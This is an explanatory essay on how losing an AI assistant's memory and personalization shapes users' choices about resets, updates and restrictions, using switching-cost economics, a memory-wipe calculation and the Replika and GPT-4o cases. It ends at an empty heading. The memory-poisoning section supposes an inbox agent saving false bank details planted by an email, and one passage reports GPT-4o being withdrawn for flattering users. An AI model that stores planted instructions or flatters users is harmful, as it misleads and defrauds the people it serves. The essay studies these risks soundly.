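# How the Cost of Losing an AI System's Memory and Personalization Affects the Limits People Place on It

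## What is personalized state, and which changes destroy it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that produce text in response to text. On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 the companies have added features that do, and by late 2026 an assistant typically holds notes about its user, the user's standing instructions and uploaded files, and sometimes has a connection to the user's email. Businesses can also train a model on their own examples. All of this is *personalized state*, which means everything an AI system has stored or learned that fits it to one user or organization.

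The prospect of losing this state may affect how willing people are to keep an AI system within limits. Clearing a memory that has picked up false or malicious content can remove useful notes along with the bad ones. Accepting a newer and safer model means giving up one whose quirks the user has learned. Someone with a lot to lose might put off either step. How much they would lose depends on where each piece of state is stored, since an event that destroys one kind often leaves another intact.

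A hypothetical freelance translator works from German into English and has used the same assistant most working days for a year. It has stored notes that she prefers British spelling and that her largest client, a pump manufacturer, wants *Laufrad* translated as "impeller". She has written a standing instruction about tone and keeps a project with a glossary for each client. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, goes through her inbox each morning and keeps notes on which jobs she turns down. One agency she works for has its own model, trained on its past translations. She has also learned, but never written down, how to phrase requests so that this particular assistant does what she wants.

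### Where each kind of state sits

A *saved memory* is text about a user that an assistant keeps and reads again in later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle stored memories, represents one user's memories as a set of short statements, $M = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$. When the user types a query $q$, the product joins the two into a single prompt, $p = [M \parallel q]$, and the model generates a response $y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Saving the translator's spelling preference adds it to $M$ but does not change $\theta$.

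That is the simplest design, and products vary it. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when past context is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late October 2026. It can draw on old chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The software writes much of the resulting profile itself. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, which found that the system had created 96 percent of them without an explicit request. If the translator lost her saved memories, she could retype the few she had asked for but would have trouble listing the rest.

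Standing instructions and project files are different in this respect because the user wrote or chose them. They are also small. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, a comparison on a personal blog, puts ChatGPT's limit for standing instructions at 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, with five files per project for free users and 25 or 40 for paying ones. The translator probably has her glossaries on her own disk anyway, but she can lose the feature that holds them in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, in October 2026 OpenAI stopped affected business customers from creating new custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Existing ones will work only until a retirement date. Customers can move the text in a custom GPT to the replacement feature with some work.

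Long-running agents accumulate more personalized state. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot uses the same memory whether its owner writes to it in the app or by text message. Since August 2026, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, Cowork, has also shared one memory with ordinary Claude chats when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes that memory as a list of short files, which the user can open and edit one at a time. An agent also has schedules, half-finished documents and permissions, which for the translator's inbox agent may be worth more than the notes in its memory.

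*Fine-tuning*, by contrast, changes $\theta$ itself by further training a general model, the *base model*, on one customer's examples. The agency's house style is then spread across the network's numbers, and the model has no separate line about a former client that someone could delete. With most commercial models, the weights also stay on the provider's servers, where the customer can use them but not copy them.

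The last kind of personalized state is what the user has learned about working with the assistant. The translator knows that her assistant rewrites too freely when she asks it to "improve" a paragraph, so she asks it to "correct" one instead. No product stores this as a setting, though traces of it remain in her old chats. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a guide for people whose preferred model is about to be retired, suggests asking Claude to review the conversations a user most appreciated and draft instructions from them. This turns some of what the user has learned into standing instructions, which are much easier to keep.

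### How memory reached the three assistants

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives that April as the launch date. The first version saved notes mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the notes became outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles a profile from past chats. It released a much-expanded version in June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. OpenAI had cut the computing power the process needs to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer to free users too.

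Google moved in the same direction. Gemini got a "saved info" list in November 2024 and the ability to refer to past chats in February 2025, according to a timeline compiled from company announcements in *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026). In August 2025, Gemini began using past chats to personalize answers without being asked, with the setting on by default (9to5Google, 2025). Free users outside Europe began to receive this feature in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026).

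Claude was the last of these assistants to add memory but developed it the fastest. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* reports that Anthropic let Claude search old chats in August 2025. A month later, Anthropic gave business customers a memory feature with a separate store for each project, which its *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented as a way to keep client work apart. Individual subscribers began getting memory in October 2025, and free users got it in March 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that on July 10, 2026, the company replaced a summary rewritten once a day with individual entries that Claude updates during a conversation.

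In late 2026, all three assistants can compile notes about a user without being asked, and the companies' pages differ mainly on defaults and on what the user can see. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and users can inspect every entry. ChatGPT shows a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details the product can still use, so users may not be able to see everything they stand to lose. Gemini lets users view, edit and delete the items they asked it to save, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. What Gemini draws from past chats depends on those chats still existing, and Google deletes Gemini activity older than 18 months unless the user changes the setting.

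### Restrictions, resets, updates and rollbacks

A *restriction* is any limit a user or developer sets on what an AI system remembers, what it can reach, or which version of it runs. The translator sets one when she turns memory off before working on a confidential contract, and another when she disconnects her inbox from the agent. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts which files, accounts and networks an AI system can reach. When Anthropic first released Cowork in January 2026, it ran on the user's computer inside an isolated virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. Anthropic notes that Cowork sessions running locally do not use Claude's memory, so this kind of isolation can already reduce continuity.

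The other three terms describe changes to what the user already has. A *reset* deletes some or all personalized state. An *update* replaces the model behind a product with a newer or changed one. In the notation above, a reset of saved memories empties $M$ and an update replaces $\theta$. A *rollback* returns a model or a memory store to an earlier version. Users can rarely roll back a model themselves, but tools for rolling back memory are starting to appear. OpenAI lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans.

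### What survives which event

The table shows how five events affect each of the five kinds of state. The entries for saved memories and instructions are mostly based on the companies' help pages. Those for agents' files, fine-tuned weights and closed accounts are inferences from where the data is stored.

| Kind of state | New chat | Memory wipe | Model update | Change of provider | Closed account |
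|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories and profiles from past chats | Survive | Lost, though some products can rebuild them from old chats | Text usually survives; the new model may use it differently | Stay behind unless the user exports them | Lost unless exported first |
| Standing instructions and project files | Survive; project files apply only inside the project | Usually survive | Survive; the new model may follow them differently | User must copy them across | Lost, apart from the user's own copies |
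| Memory files of long-running agents | Survive | Lost if the agent shares the chat memory; working files may remain | Files usually survive; the new model may use them differently | Mostly stay behind, along with schedules and permissions | Lost unless exported first |
| Fine-tuned weights | Survive | Survive | Do not transfer; the customer must train again on the new base model | Stay behind, unless the customer holds the weights | Lost, unless the customer holds the weights |
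| Prompts and habits fitted to one model | Survive | Survive | User keeps them; they may fit badly | User keeps them; they may fit badly | User keeps them, with no model to use them on |

Starting a new chat is the mildest of these events. People who want a blank start can use ChatGPT's temporary chats or Claude's incognito chats, which add nothing to memory and leave existing memories unchanged.

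"Memory wipe" covers actions with different consequences. In Claude, a user can pause memory, which keeps the existing entries but stops their use, or reset it, which deletes every entry, including each project's separate memories. Anthropic says a reset cannot be undone. ChatGPT's nearest equivalent, "Delete and turn off memory", removes the memories shown in the summary but leaves past chats in place, and if the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. The translator would therefore lose less, but if she wiped the memory to get rid of something false, the source of the error may still be in her history. To remove a detail thoroughly, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. Gemini has the same problem on a smaller scale. To erase a detail drawn from a connected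 app, Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either one could supply the detail again.

Someone other than the user can also wipe the memory. When the owner of a company's Claude account turns memory off for the organization, even as a precaution, every employee's entries disappear immediately.

Text is easy to move, so changing provider doesn't have to cause the total loss that the table's first three rows suggest. Tools such as the one in Google's *Make the switch* now help users get a summary from the old assistant and paste it into the new one. Fine-tuned weights can't be moved this way. A customer who kept the training examples can run the training again elsewhere, but the result will be a different model.

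### What a model update changes

An update mostly leaves the text of saved memories intact. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, a help page for people whose usual model is going away, says that prior conversations can carry over to newer models, as can what a user has shared about their interests, preferences and goals. It adds that "tone or style may change". In the notation above, $M$ stays the same while $\theta$ becomes $\theta'$, so the new model may answer the same question quite differently even though it receives the same notes.

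*PersistBench* gives a sense of how differently models use the same memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models identical sets of 4 to 16 memories per case, including 100 cases with questions that could be answered well only by using those memories. A second model graded the answers and failed any that used the relevant memories only partly or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 53 percent of these cases, and its later GPT-5.2 failed 23 percent. The benchmark also measured the opposite error, letting a memory from one area intrude on an unrelated question. GPT-4o did this at least once in three attempts on 13 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 on 4 percent. For the translator, this second error would mean that a model that remembers to translate *Laufrad* as "impeller" in the pump manuals also does so in a museum catalogue about early bicycles, where the word means a wheel.

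These figures need careful interpretation because several releases separate the two models, the test ran GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and the researchers chose the cases partly for difficulty. The newer model did improve, using the notes more often where they helped and less often where they did not, so an update can make the same memories more valuable. But the translator will have corrected for the old model's failings, for example by repeating the client's terms in every request, and those corrections now have no effect or cause problems.

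Providers promise the least here. Anthropic recommends memory, chat search and projects to help a new model adapt, but concedes that such strategies "can only go so far" towards reproducing a particular model. Some users mind the difference, and the best-known case is the protest over GPT-4o's retirement. Model changes are also frequent. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models about a year after release, and it releases new ones more often than that. Between November 24, 2025 and September 22, 2026, it launched six successive versions of Opus, one of its main model lines, so a user who always moved to the newest version changed models five times in ten months.

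Updates to the memory system are a separate risk that the table does not cover. After redesigning its memory system in 2026, Anthropic moved most users to the new version. Anyone who thought something was missing had until September 9 to export the old version, find the lost passage and paste it back. To do this, the translator would first have had to notice a gap in notes she had mostly not written herself.

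## How should the cost of losing state affect a user's choices?

A user who gives up personalized state incurs what economists call a *switching cost*, which is whatever someone loses or must redo when moving from one product or version to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces such costs to investments that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next. For example, someone who changes banks has to close one account and open another, and someone who changes software has to learn a new package. Airlines create switching costs on purpose with frequent-flyer schemes. *Lock-in* occurs when the buyer stays because the switching cost exceeds the gain from a better product.

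*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a longer survey, distinguishes learning costs from transactional ones. Someone who has learned two products can return to the first without learning it again, whereas someone who rents equipment pays to return it and rent again with every switch. The translator would face both kinds of cost. Getting a feel for how an assistant interprets "correct" is a learning cost, and reconnecting her inbox to a new agent is a transactional one. Farrell and Klemperer add that switching costs can arise between products of the same company, as they did among IBM's computers before the compatible System/360 line. Economists have mostly studied moves between companies, but an update can impose the same kind of cost on a customer who stays with the same company.

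The theory also explains why a provider benefits. In its simplest form, two sellers with equal costs compete for one customer over two periods, and changing seller costs the customer $s$. In the second period, the customer's current seller can charge almost $s$ more than its rival without losing the sale. Both sellers foresee this and cut their first-period price by $s$ to win the customer, so the customer pays the same total over both periods as without switching costs. The same reasoning applies to terms other than price. If leaving would cost the translator $100, her provider can offer privacy and controls over her agent that are worth up to $100 less to her than a rival's before she has a reason to leave. An early discount may compensate her financially, but it doesn't make leaving later any easier.

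### Memory as a switching cost

Unlike a bank account, personalized state keeps improving. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models companies that learn from repeated use by the same customer. A rival that has never served that customer starts without this learning, so the switching cost can rise with every month of use.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply a similar idea to AI. Their "memory power asymmetry" is the imbalance when one side of a relationship, usually a company with an AI system, can record and retrieve the shared history far better than the other. Their proposition 5.5 is that, in markets where AI memory is central to a product's value, a greater asymmetry in favor of leading firms raises memory-based switching costs and those firms' long-term share of customers' interactions,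 which adds to market concentration. Customers who leave lose tailored memory and must teach their preferences again, and leaving is also psychologically harder if the memory contains intimate disclosures. Strong rights to move data between providers would weaken the effect.

Dorri and Zwick describe their paper as conceptual and report no data, so the proposition is a hypothesis. They suggest testing it by observing how many customers leave when a platform changes its memory policy. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI memory is the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created, also without measurements. Brcic does, however, propose two useful measures, the productivity a user loses by switching and the time the user needs to reach equal performance on the new platform.

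### What a reset costs

A simple calculation needs little more than those two quantities. Let $V$ be the number of hours a month that personalized state saves its user, and $T$ the number of months it takes to rebuild after a reset. If the savings return at a steady rate, the total loss is

$$L = \int_0^T V\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)dt = \frac{VT}{2}.$$

Suppose the translator's assistant saves her 4 hours a month because of what it has stored, and that rebuilding this after a reset takes 6 months. Her savings drop to zero at the reset, recover to 2 hours a month after 3 months, and return to 4 after 6 months. Over that period she loses an average of 2 hours a month, or 12 hours in total.

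Now suppose that an update would save her 8 hours over the time she expects to use it, but would destroy all her state. She should refuse it, since she would lose 12 hours to gain 8. If a fraction $f$ of the state survives, the loss falls to $(1-f)VT/2$. If half survives, she loses only 6 hours and should accept the update. A provider can therefore get users to accept an update by preserving their state, as well as by improving the model.

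The formula with $f$ assumes that the missing part still takes the full $T$ months to rebuild. This is reasonable when an assistant relearns a preference only when the relevant job, such as a client's half-yearly catalogue, comes up again. If half the state took only half as long to rebuild, the loss would be 3 hours instead of 6, and the case for accepting would be stronger.

A user who resets after $m$ months, before the state is complete, also loses less, at $Vm(1 - m/2T)$ hours. For the translator, that is about 3.7 hours after one month, 9 after three and 12 after six. She loses the least by resetting early, when she has also had the least time to notice a problem.

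Most updates destroy less than the one in this example, and $f$ stays close to 1 for saved notes. A memory wipe or a closed account brings $f$ much closer to 0.

### When to wipe a suspect memory

Users face a different decision about the same loss when they suspect *memory poisoning*, meaning that someone has planted false or malicious content in an AI system's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. Suppose the translator's inbox agent has read a suspicious email and may have saved a false note with new bank details for one of her clients' payments. She can't tell whether it did. If she values her time at $50 an hour, wiping the memory costs her $600. If the note exists and she leaves it there, the harm will be $10,000.

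If $p$ is the probability that the memory is corrupted, keeping it has an expected cost of $p \times \$10{,}000$. She should therefore wipe it only if $p$ exceeds 600/10,000, or 6 percent.

This threshold assumes that she bears all the harm. If three-quarters of it falls on her client, her own expected cost is only $p \times \$2{,}500$, and she has a reason to wipe the memory only when $p$ exceeds 24 percent. Suppose $p$ is 15 percent. The total expected harm is $1,500, which exceeds the $600 cost of wiping, but her share is only $375, so she keeps the memory. Whenever $p$ is between 6 and 24 percent, keeping the memory is better for her but worse for her and her client combined.

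| State that survives | Cost of wiping | Threshold if the user bears all the harm | Threshold if the user bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | 6% | 24% |
| Half | $300 | 3% | 12% |
| Nine-tenths | $60 | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The table shows two ways to close the gap. A contract that made the translator pay for her client's losses would move her from the right-hand column to the one beside it. A tool that removed the harmful entries and kept the rest would move her down the rows, if it found them all.

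The opposite mistake is also possible. An administrator who can turn off memory for a whole company may be held responsible for a security breach, but doesn't lose the hours that employees lose when memory is wiped. The administrator therefore has a reason to wipe it at a probability well below 6 percent.

The thresholds also assume that a wipe works, but it may not if the product rebuilds memories from old chats. If wiping removes the problem only half the time, it prevents half as much expected harm for the same $600, and the threshold doubles to 12 percent. $p$ is the hardest number to obtain because a user who sees only a summary of the memory has little basis for estimating it.

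### Two opposite effects on restrictions

So far, valuable state has made users more reluctant to restrict the system. The $600 loss counts against any restriction that discards state, such as a full reset, and smaller losses count against restrictions that make it unavailable, such as working in a sandbox without memory. The $600 is also a reason to protect the state from accidents and attacks.

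If the translator has a 10 percent chance each year of losing her memory store by accident, a complete backup saves her $60 a year on average. If the store were worth twice as much, the backup would save her $120. Approval of memory writes, where the agent must ask before it saves anything new, is also worth more when the store is worth more. A corrupted memory costs her $2,500 for her share of the harm and $600 for the store she then has to wipe, so each percentage point that approval takes off the risk is worth $31 to her. She can weigh that against the time she spends reading requests.

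Inspection also becomes attractive. Suppose she bears all the harm and puts the chance of corruption at 10 percent. Wiping at once costs $600. With a perfectly reliable check, she would wipe only if she found corruption, at an average cost of $60. The check is therefore worth up to $540 to her, or nearly eleven hours of her time.

The user can also keep the state by limiting what the agent can reach. If stopping it from sending payment details cuts the possible harm to $1,000, wiping is no longer worthwhile unless the chance of corruption exceeds 60 percent. She can then keep a memory she doesn't fully trust, but she has to do some of the agent's work herself.

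These calculations lead to predictions that studies could test:

- Among users who face the same risk, those with more valuable state will postpone resets longer and more often refuse updates that discard it.
- The same users will make more backups, inspect memories more often and more readily require approval for new ones.
- Giving users a backup they can restore selectively will make them more willing to wipe, because they lose less by it.
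- Users who bear little of the harm will keep suspect memories longer than those who bear all of it.

A survey that only counted how many safety settings people use could miss both effects, since one would offset the other. Comparing heavy users with light ones could also mislead, because heavy users probably know more about the settings. A better test would be to offer a usable backup to a random half of a group, then ask everyone to reset.

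### Attachment beyond the hours saved

People may also resist giving up state for reasons other than the hours involved. One is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Another is the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. In the best-known experiments on the endowment effect, students who had just received a mug asked roughly twice as much to sell it as other students would pay to buy one.

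Researchers have repeated the original loss-aversion questions in many countries and mostly found the same pattern, though often a weaker one. The gap between buying and selling prices also appears repeatedly, but it shrinks or disappears under some experimental procedures and among experienced traders. No published experiment appears to have measured either effect for an assistant's memory, so applying them here is an extrapolation.

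If loss aversion applies, it can reverse the update decision. Suppose the translator counts each lost hour as two. An update that takes 6 hours of her time and saves 8 feels like a loss of 12 against a gain of 8, so she refuses it even though it would leave her 2 hours better off. The threshold for the suspect memory stays at 6 percent, because the lost notes and the possible fraud are both losses and both are doubled. Other tendencies could move the threshold in either direction, since people often gamble to avoid a certain loss but also exaggerate small chances of a large loss.

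Farrell and Klemperer mention a related mechanism in which people come to prefer products they have already chosen or received, which reduces the discomfort of doubting their own choice. Their survey cites Shum's estimate that households behave as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. A cereal brand stores nothing about its buyer, so such a large estimate presumably reflects habit and taste. Some loyalty to an assistant may likewise have little to do with its memory.

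*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. In its survey, 139 ChatGPT users rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT out of 5. Those whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, and those who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. However, people who began with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey, which would produce a gap even if users felt no attachment.

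For some users, rebuilding isn't possible. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who could recreate a character on another service but said "it would not feel like the same companion". In the calculation above, neither $T$ nor the loss has an upper limit for this person, so the formula suits the translator's glossaries better than a relationship.

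### What memory is worth to users

No study appears to have directly measured the value of an assistant's memory, so the translator's 4 hours a month are an illustration. Farrell and Klemperer found only a few direct measurements of switching costs for products of any kind.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to putting a price on personalization. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, between $0 and $10, though no money changed hands. People bid $0.43 a week more for a model fine-tuned to their own earlier ratings than for the unmodified one. But they also bid $0.33 more for a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, so fitting the model to the individual added only $0.10,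 a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

The fourth model received a description of the user in its prompt, which is closer to how saved memory works. People bid $0.22 a week less for it than for the unmodified model. This doesn't show that memory is worthless, because the description contained only demographic details or a summary of old preferences, and the model's shorter answers explained much of its poor result. The conversations were also about values, controversies and wellbeing, which don't require a saved glossary. Still, $0.10 a week is about $5 a year, whereas the translator's assumed savings are $2,400 a year. Losing state may matter a great deal to people who do repetitive professional work and very little to many others.

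*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked with an AI model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received the person's answers to a survey, and a third's received nothing. People whose model had the summaries noticed the memory and rated the model as clearly more personalized, but they did not find it more useful or competent, or feel closer to it. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days in every group, including the one whose model received nothing.

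Five days is much shorter than the six months in the example, and relationship advice may benefit less from stored detail than translation does. Still, the result suggests that some of the value people see in a familiar assistant comes from repeated use rather than from its memory. That value might survive a memory wipe but could still be lost when the model changes.

In Awan and colleagues' survey, 19 of the 159 people who named a missing feature asked for long-term memory across conversations, making it the second most common request. These requests don't show what users would give up to keep memory. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, asked US users to choose repeatedly between hypothetical subscriptions whose prices and privacy terms varied at random. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20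 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. The experiment did not include memory, but a similar one could measure what users would give up for it by offering plans that keep or discard it.

### Does a better model outweigh lost context?

The strongest challenge to this argument is that AI models improve so quickly that lost context hardly matters. If a new model saves $g$ extra hours a month and the user keeps it for $H$ months, switching saves time overall when $gH$ exceeds the hours lost, $(1-f)VT/2$. For the translator, who loses 12 hours, a model that saves 2 more hours a month makes up the loss after six months, and one that saves 6 more does so after two.

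Market evidence fits this. In an October 2026 working paper, described in Nordqvist (2026), *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The data covered 174 million US consumers (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), gives more results. About 45 percent of OpenAI's paying customers were still paying a year after their first payment, compared with 33 percent for xAI, 30 percent for Anthropic and 25 percent for Google. Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70 percent. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it from a rival or renewed rose by about 25 percent that month.

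Those figures rule out strong lock-in to paid subscriptions for most customers. They are weaker evidence about memory, because someone who stops paying can often keep a free account with its memories intact. The card records also don't include how much state each person had, so we can't tell from them whether those with the most to lose stayed longer.

Many people avoid the choice by using several assistants. In Zou's survey of 1,999 users in June 2026, four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent deliberately used different ones for different tasks. Awan and colleagues found that 82 percent of their respondents, who came largely from technology forums, used at least two, and concluded that switching costs were negligible. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because someone can open a second assistant without giving up anything stored in the first. The translator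 could draft emails in Gemini for a year and still lose 12 hours if she wiped the other assistant's memory, which she relies on for pump manuals.

Software developers who use OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, have little state to lose when they switch models because they generally keep their own prompts and data. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models there gained users rapidly and that their use stabilized within weeks. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose weights are not public, handled about 80 percent of the marketplace's traffic between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 23 percent, although their total use was still growing. The paper lists chat history among the things that discourage users elsewhere from switching,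 but it doesn't measure the size of that effect.

Better AI could reduce the switching cost, because agents can copy files, convert formats and test new connections, which would shorten $T$. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in based only on the work of migrating will disappear, while context that a customer cannot export will remain a barrier. But a model that uses the same notes more effectively raises $V$, and so raises the cost of losing those notes.

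The objection is much weaker for restrictions that bring no new capability. A user who moves to a stronger model gets better performance in return for the lost context. Someone who wipes a suspect memory, or moves an agent into a sandbox without its notes, has the same model with less to work from, and benefits only from a lower risk of harm. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* reports that about three-quarters of free users in a May 2026 poll would move to another free service if quality fell. But the poll asked about a loss of quality that users would notice, and they may not notice a poisoned memory until it has done harm.

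## Do users resist updates to assistants they have grown used to?

If people resist change because they would lose an assistant's memory and personalization, they should object when a company alters an assistant they have used for months. Researchers have studied two such cases in detail. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, removed a feature that subscribers were paying for. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Users protested both times, and both companies partly reversed the change.

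It is harder to establish what those users were defending, because an update can take several things from them at once.

| What the user loses | How the translator would notice | What would give it back |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state | Her notes or old chats are gone | A backup or an export |
| A familiar model | The tone is different, and her usual phrasing no longer gets the results she wants | Access to the old model, or a new one that behaves like it |
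| Choice | The old model disappears from the menu without warning | Notice, and a way to decline or postpone the update |

The table groups the translator's phrasing habits with the familiar model because no copy of her data would make them work again. If protesters mainly feared losing their stored notes and chats, better backups would make people more willing to accept updates. Backups would help much less if protesters wanted the old model's manner or objected to having no say.

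### Replika's removal of erotic role play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere. The feature had been part of a subscription costing about $20 a month. Roughly half of Replika's users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Chatbots that had joined in the role play now answered "let's change the subject", and users did not know why this had happened or whether it would last. On March 24, Luka let everyone who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version.

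For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the tone of each post. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to about 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63.

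The raw counts exaggerate the shift in opinion, because people were also posting four times as often. Negative posts rose from about 25 percent to 38 percent of all posts. That is still a clear change, and it was not seasonal, since the negative share hardly moved in the same weeks of 2022. Replika's users did not react this way to every update. The negative share fell slightly after the company added a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023.

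Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labeled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the writer's chatbot, and 40 of the 100 described losing it altogether. Yet the chatbots were still there, and De Freitas and colleagues do not report that Luka deleted anyone's chats or memories. They explain the reaction by *identity discontinuity*, meaning users no longer saw the companion as the same one. They draw on earlier psychological research, which found that people regard a change in someone's morality or personality as a greater break in identity than a loss of memories. If people judge chatbots the same way, they will not accept a companion with a new manner as the one they knew, even if its memories are intact.

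### An option to go back

Reddit posts can't show what would have happened without the update, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined that the company behind their app had updated it that day. Some read that their companion behaved exactly as before, and others that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that users could return to the original companion. Everyone then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn the original.

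| Imagined update | No option to revert | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to revert cut mourning by almost 12 points when the update was harmful. It did not return people to where they would have been without the update, which suggests that part of the damage came from learning that the company could change their companion at all. When nothing had changed, the same option nearly doubled mourning. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference between the versions. Offering a rollback may reassure users who dislike an update but unsettle some who had noticed nothing wrong.

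A second experiment, with 302 companion users, tested reactions to improvements. One group imagined a companion that understood context better and stayed on topic. Their mourning scores averaged 21.4, compared with 13.9 in a group whose companion had not changed. Another group, who imagined that new abilities let their companion talk with more than 8,000 other users at once and be in love with over 600 of them, averaged 40.0. Both upgrade groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. People can evidently recognize an upgrade and still feel a loss, but the 7.5-point difference between the first group and the unchanged group is small, and it is weak evidence of whether users would refuse the better model.

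The updates were imagined, and 77 percent of participants in the first experiment had no subscription, so most had less at stake than the Replika subscribers of 2023. The ratings also measured feelings rather than decisions. One supplementary study comes closer to testing the prediction that people with more to lose resist more. It found that a perceived change of identity led to more mourning among users who had invested more in the app. However, the researchers measured investment by subscription status, and someone can pay for a companion for a week without building any history with it.

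### The replacement, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On August 7, 2025, 451 days later, it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Within hours, people were posting petitions and farewells on X, many under the hashtag #keep4o.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). That was enough for some users. One Reddit user, quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of reactions to model releases, called GPT-5 a disaster but said the world felt "semi-acceptable again" now that users could go back.

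The reprieve lasted about six months. During that time OpenAI began switching some sensitive conversations to other models regardless of the user's choice, and users objected to that too. On January 29, 2026, the company gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business customers could keep the model inside their custom GPTs until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Posting under #keep4o then reached its highest level, above the August peak, but this time OpenAI did not change course. It has since given longer notice for some models, including 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It retired both from ChatGPT in the summer of 2026.

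In the January announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for having brought GPT-4o back. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The need for time is an ordinary switching cost. The preference for warmth is different, because spending time adapting doesn't make the new model behave like the old one. OpenAI tried to address this preference by changing the product, and said the feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

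The protest also delayed a change that OpenAI considered an improvement in safety. OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and had described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The people most attached to GPT-4o were therefore trying to keep the model that OpenAI thought more likely to make them dependent, and they succeeded for 190 days.

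### What the protesters said they had lost

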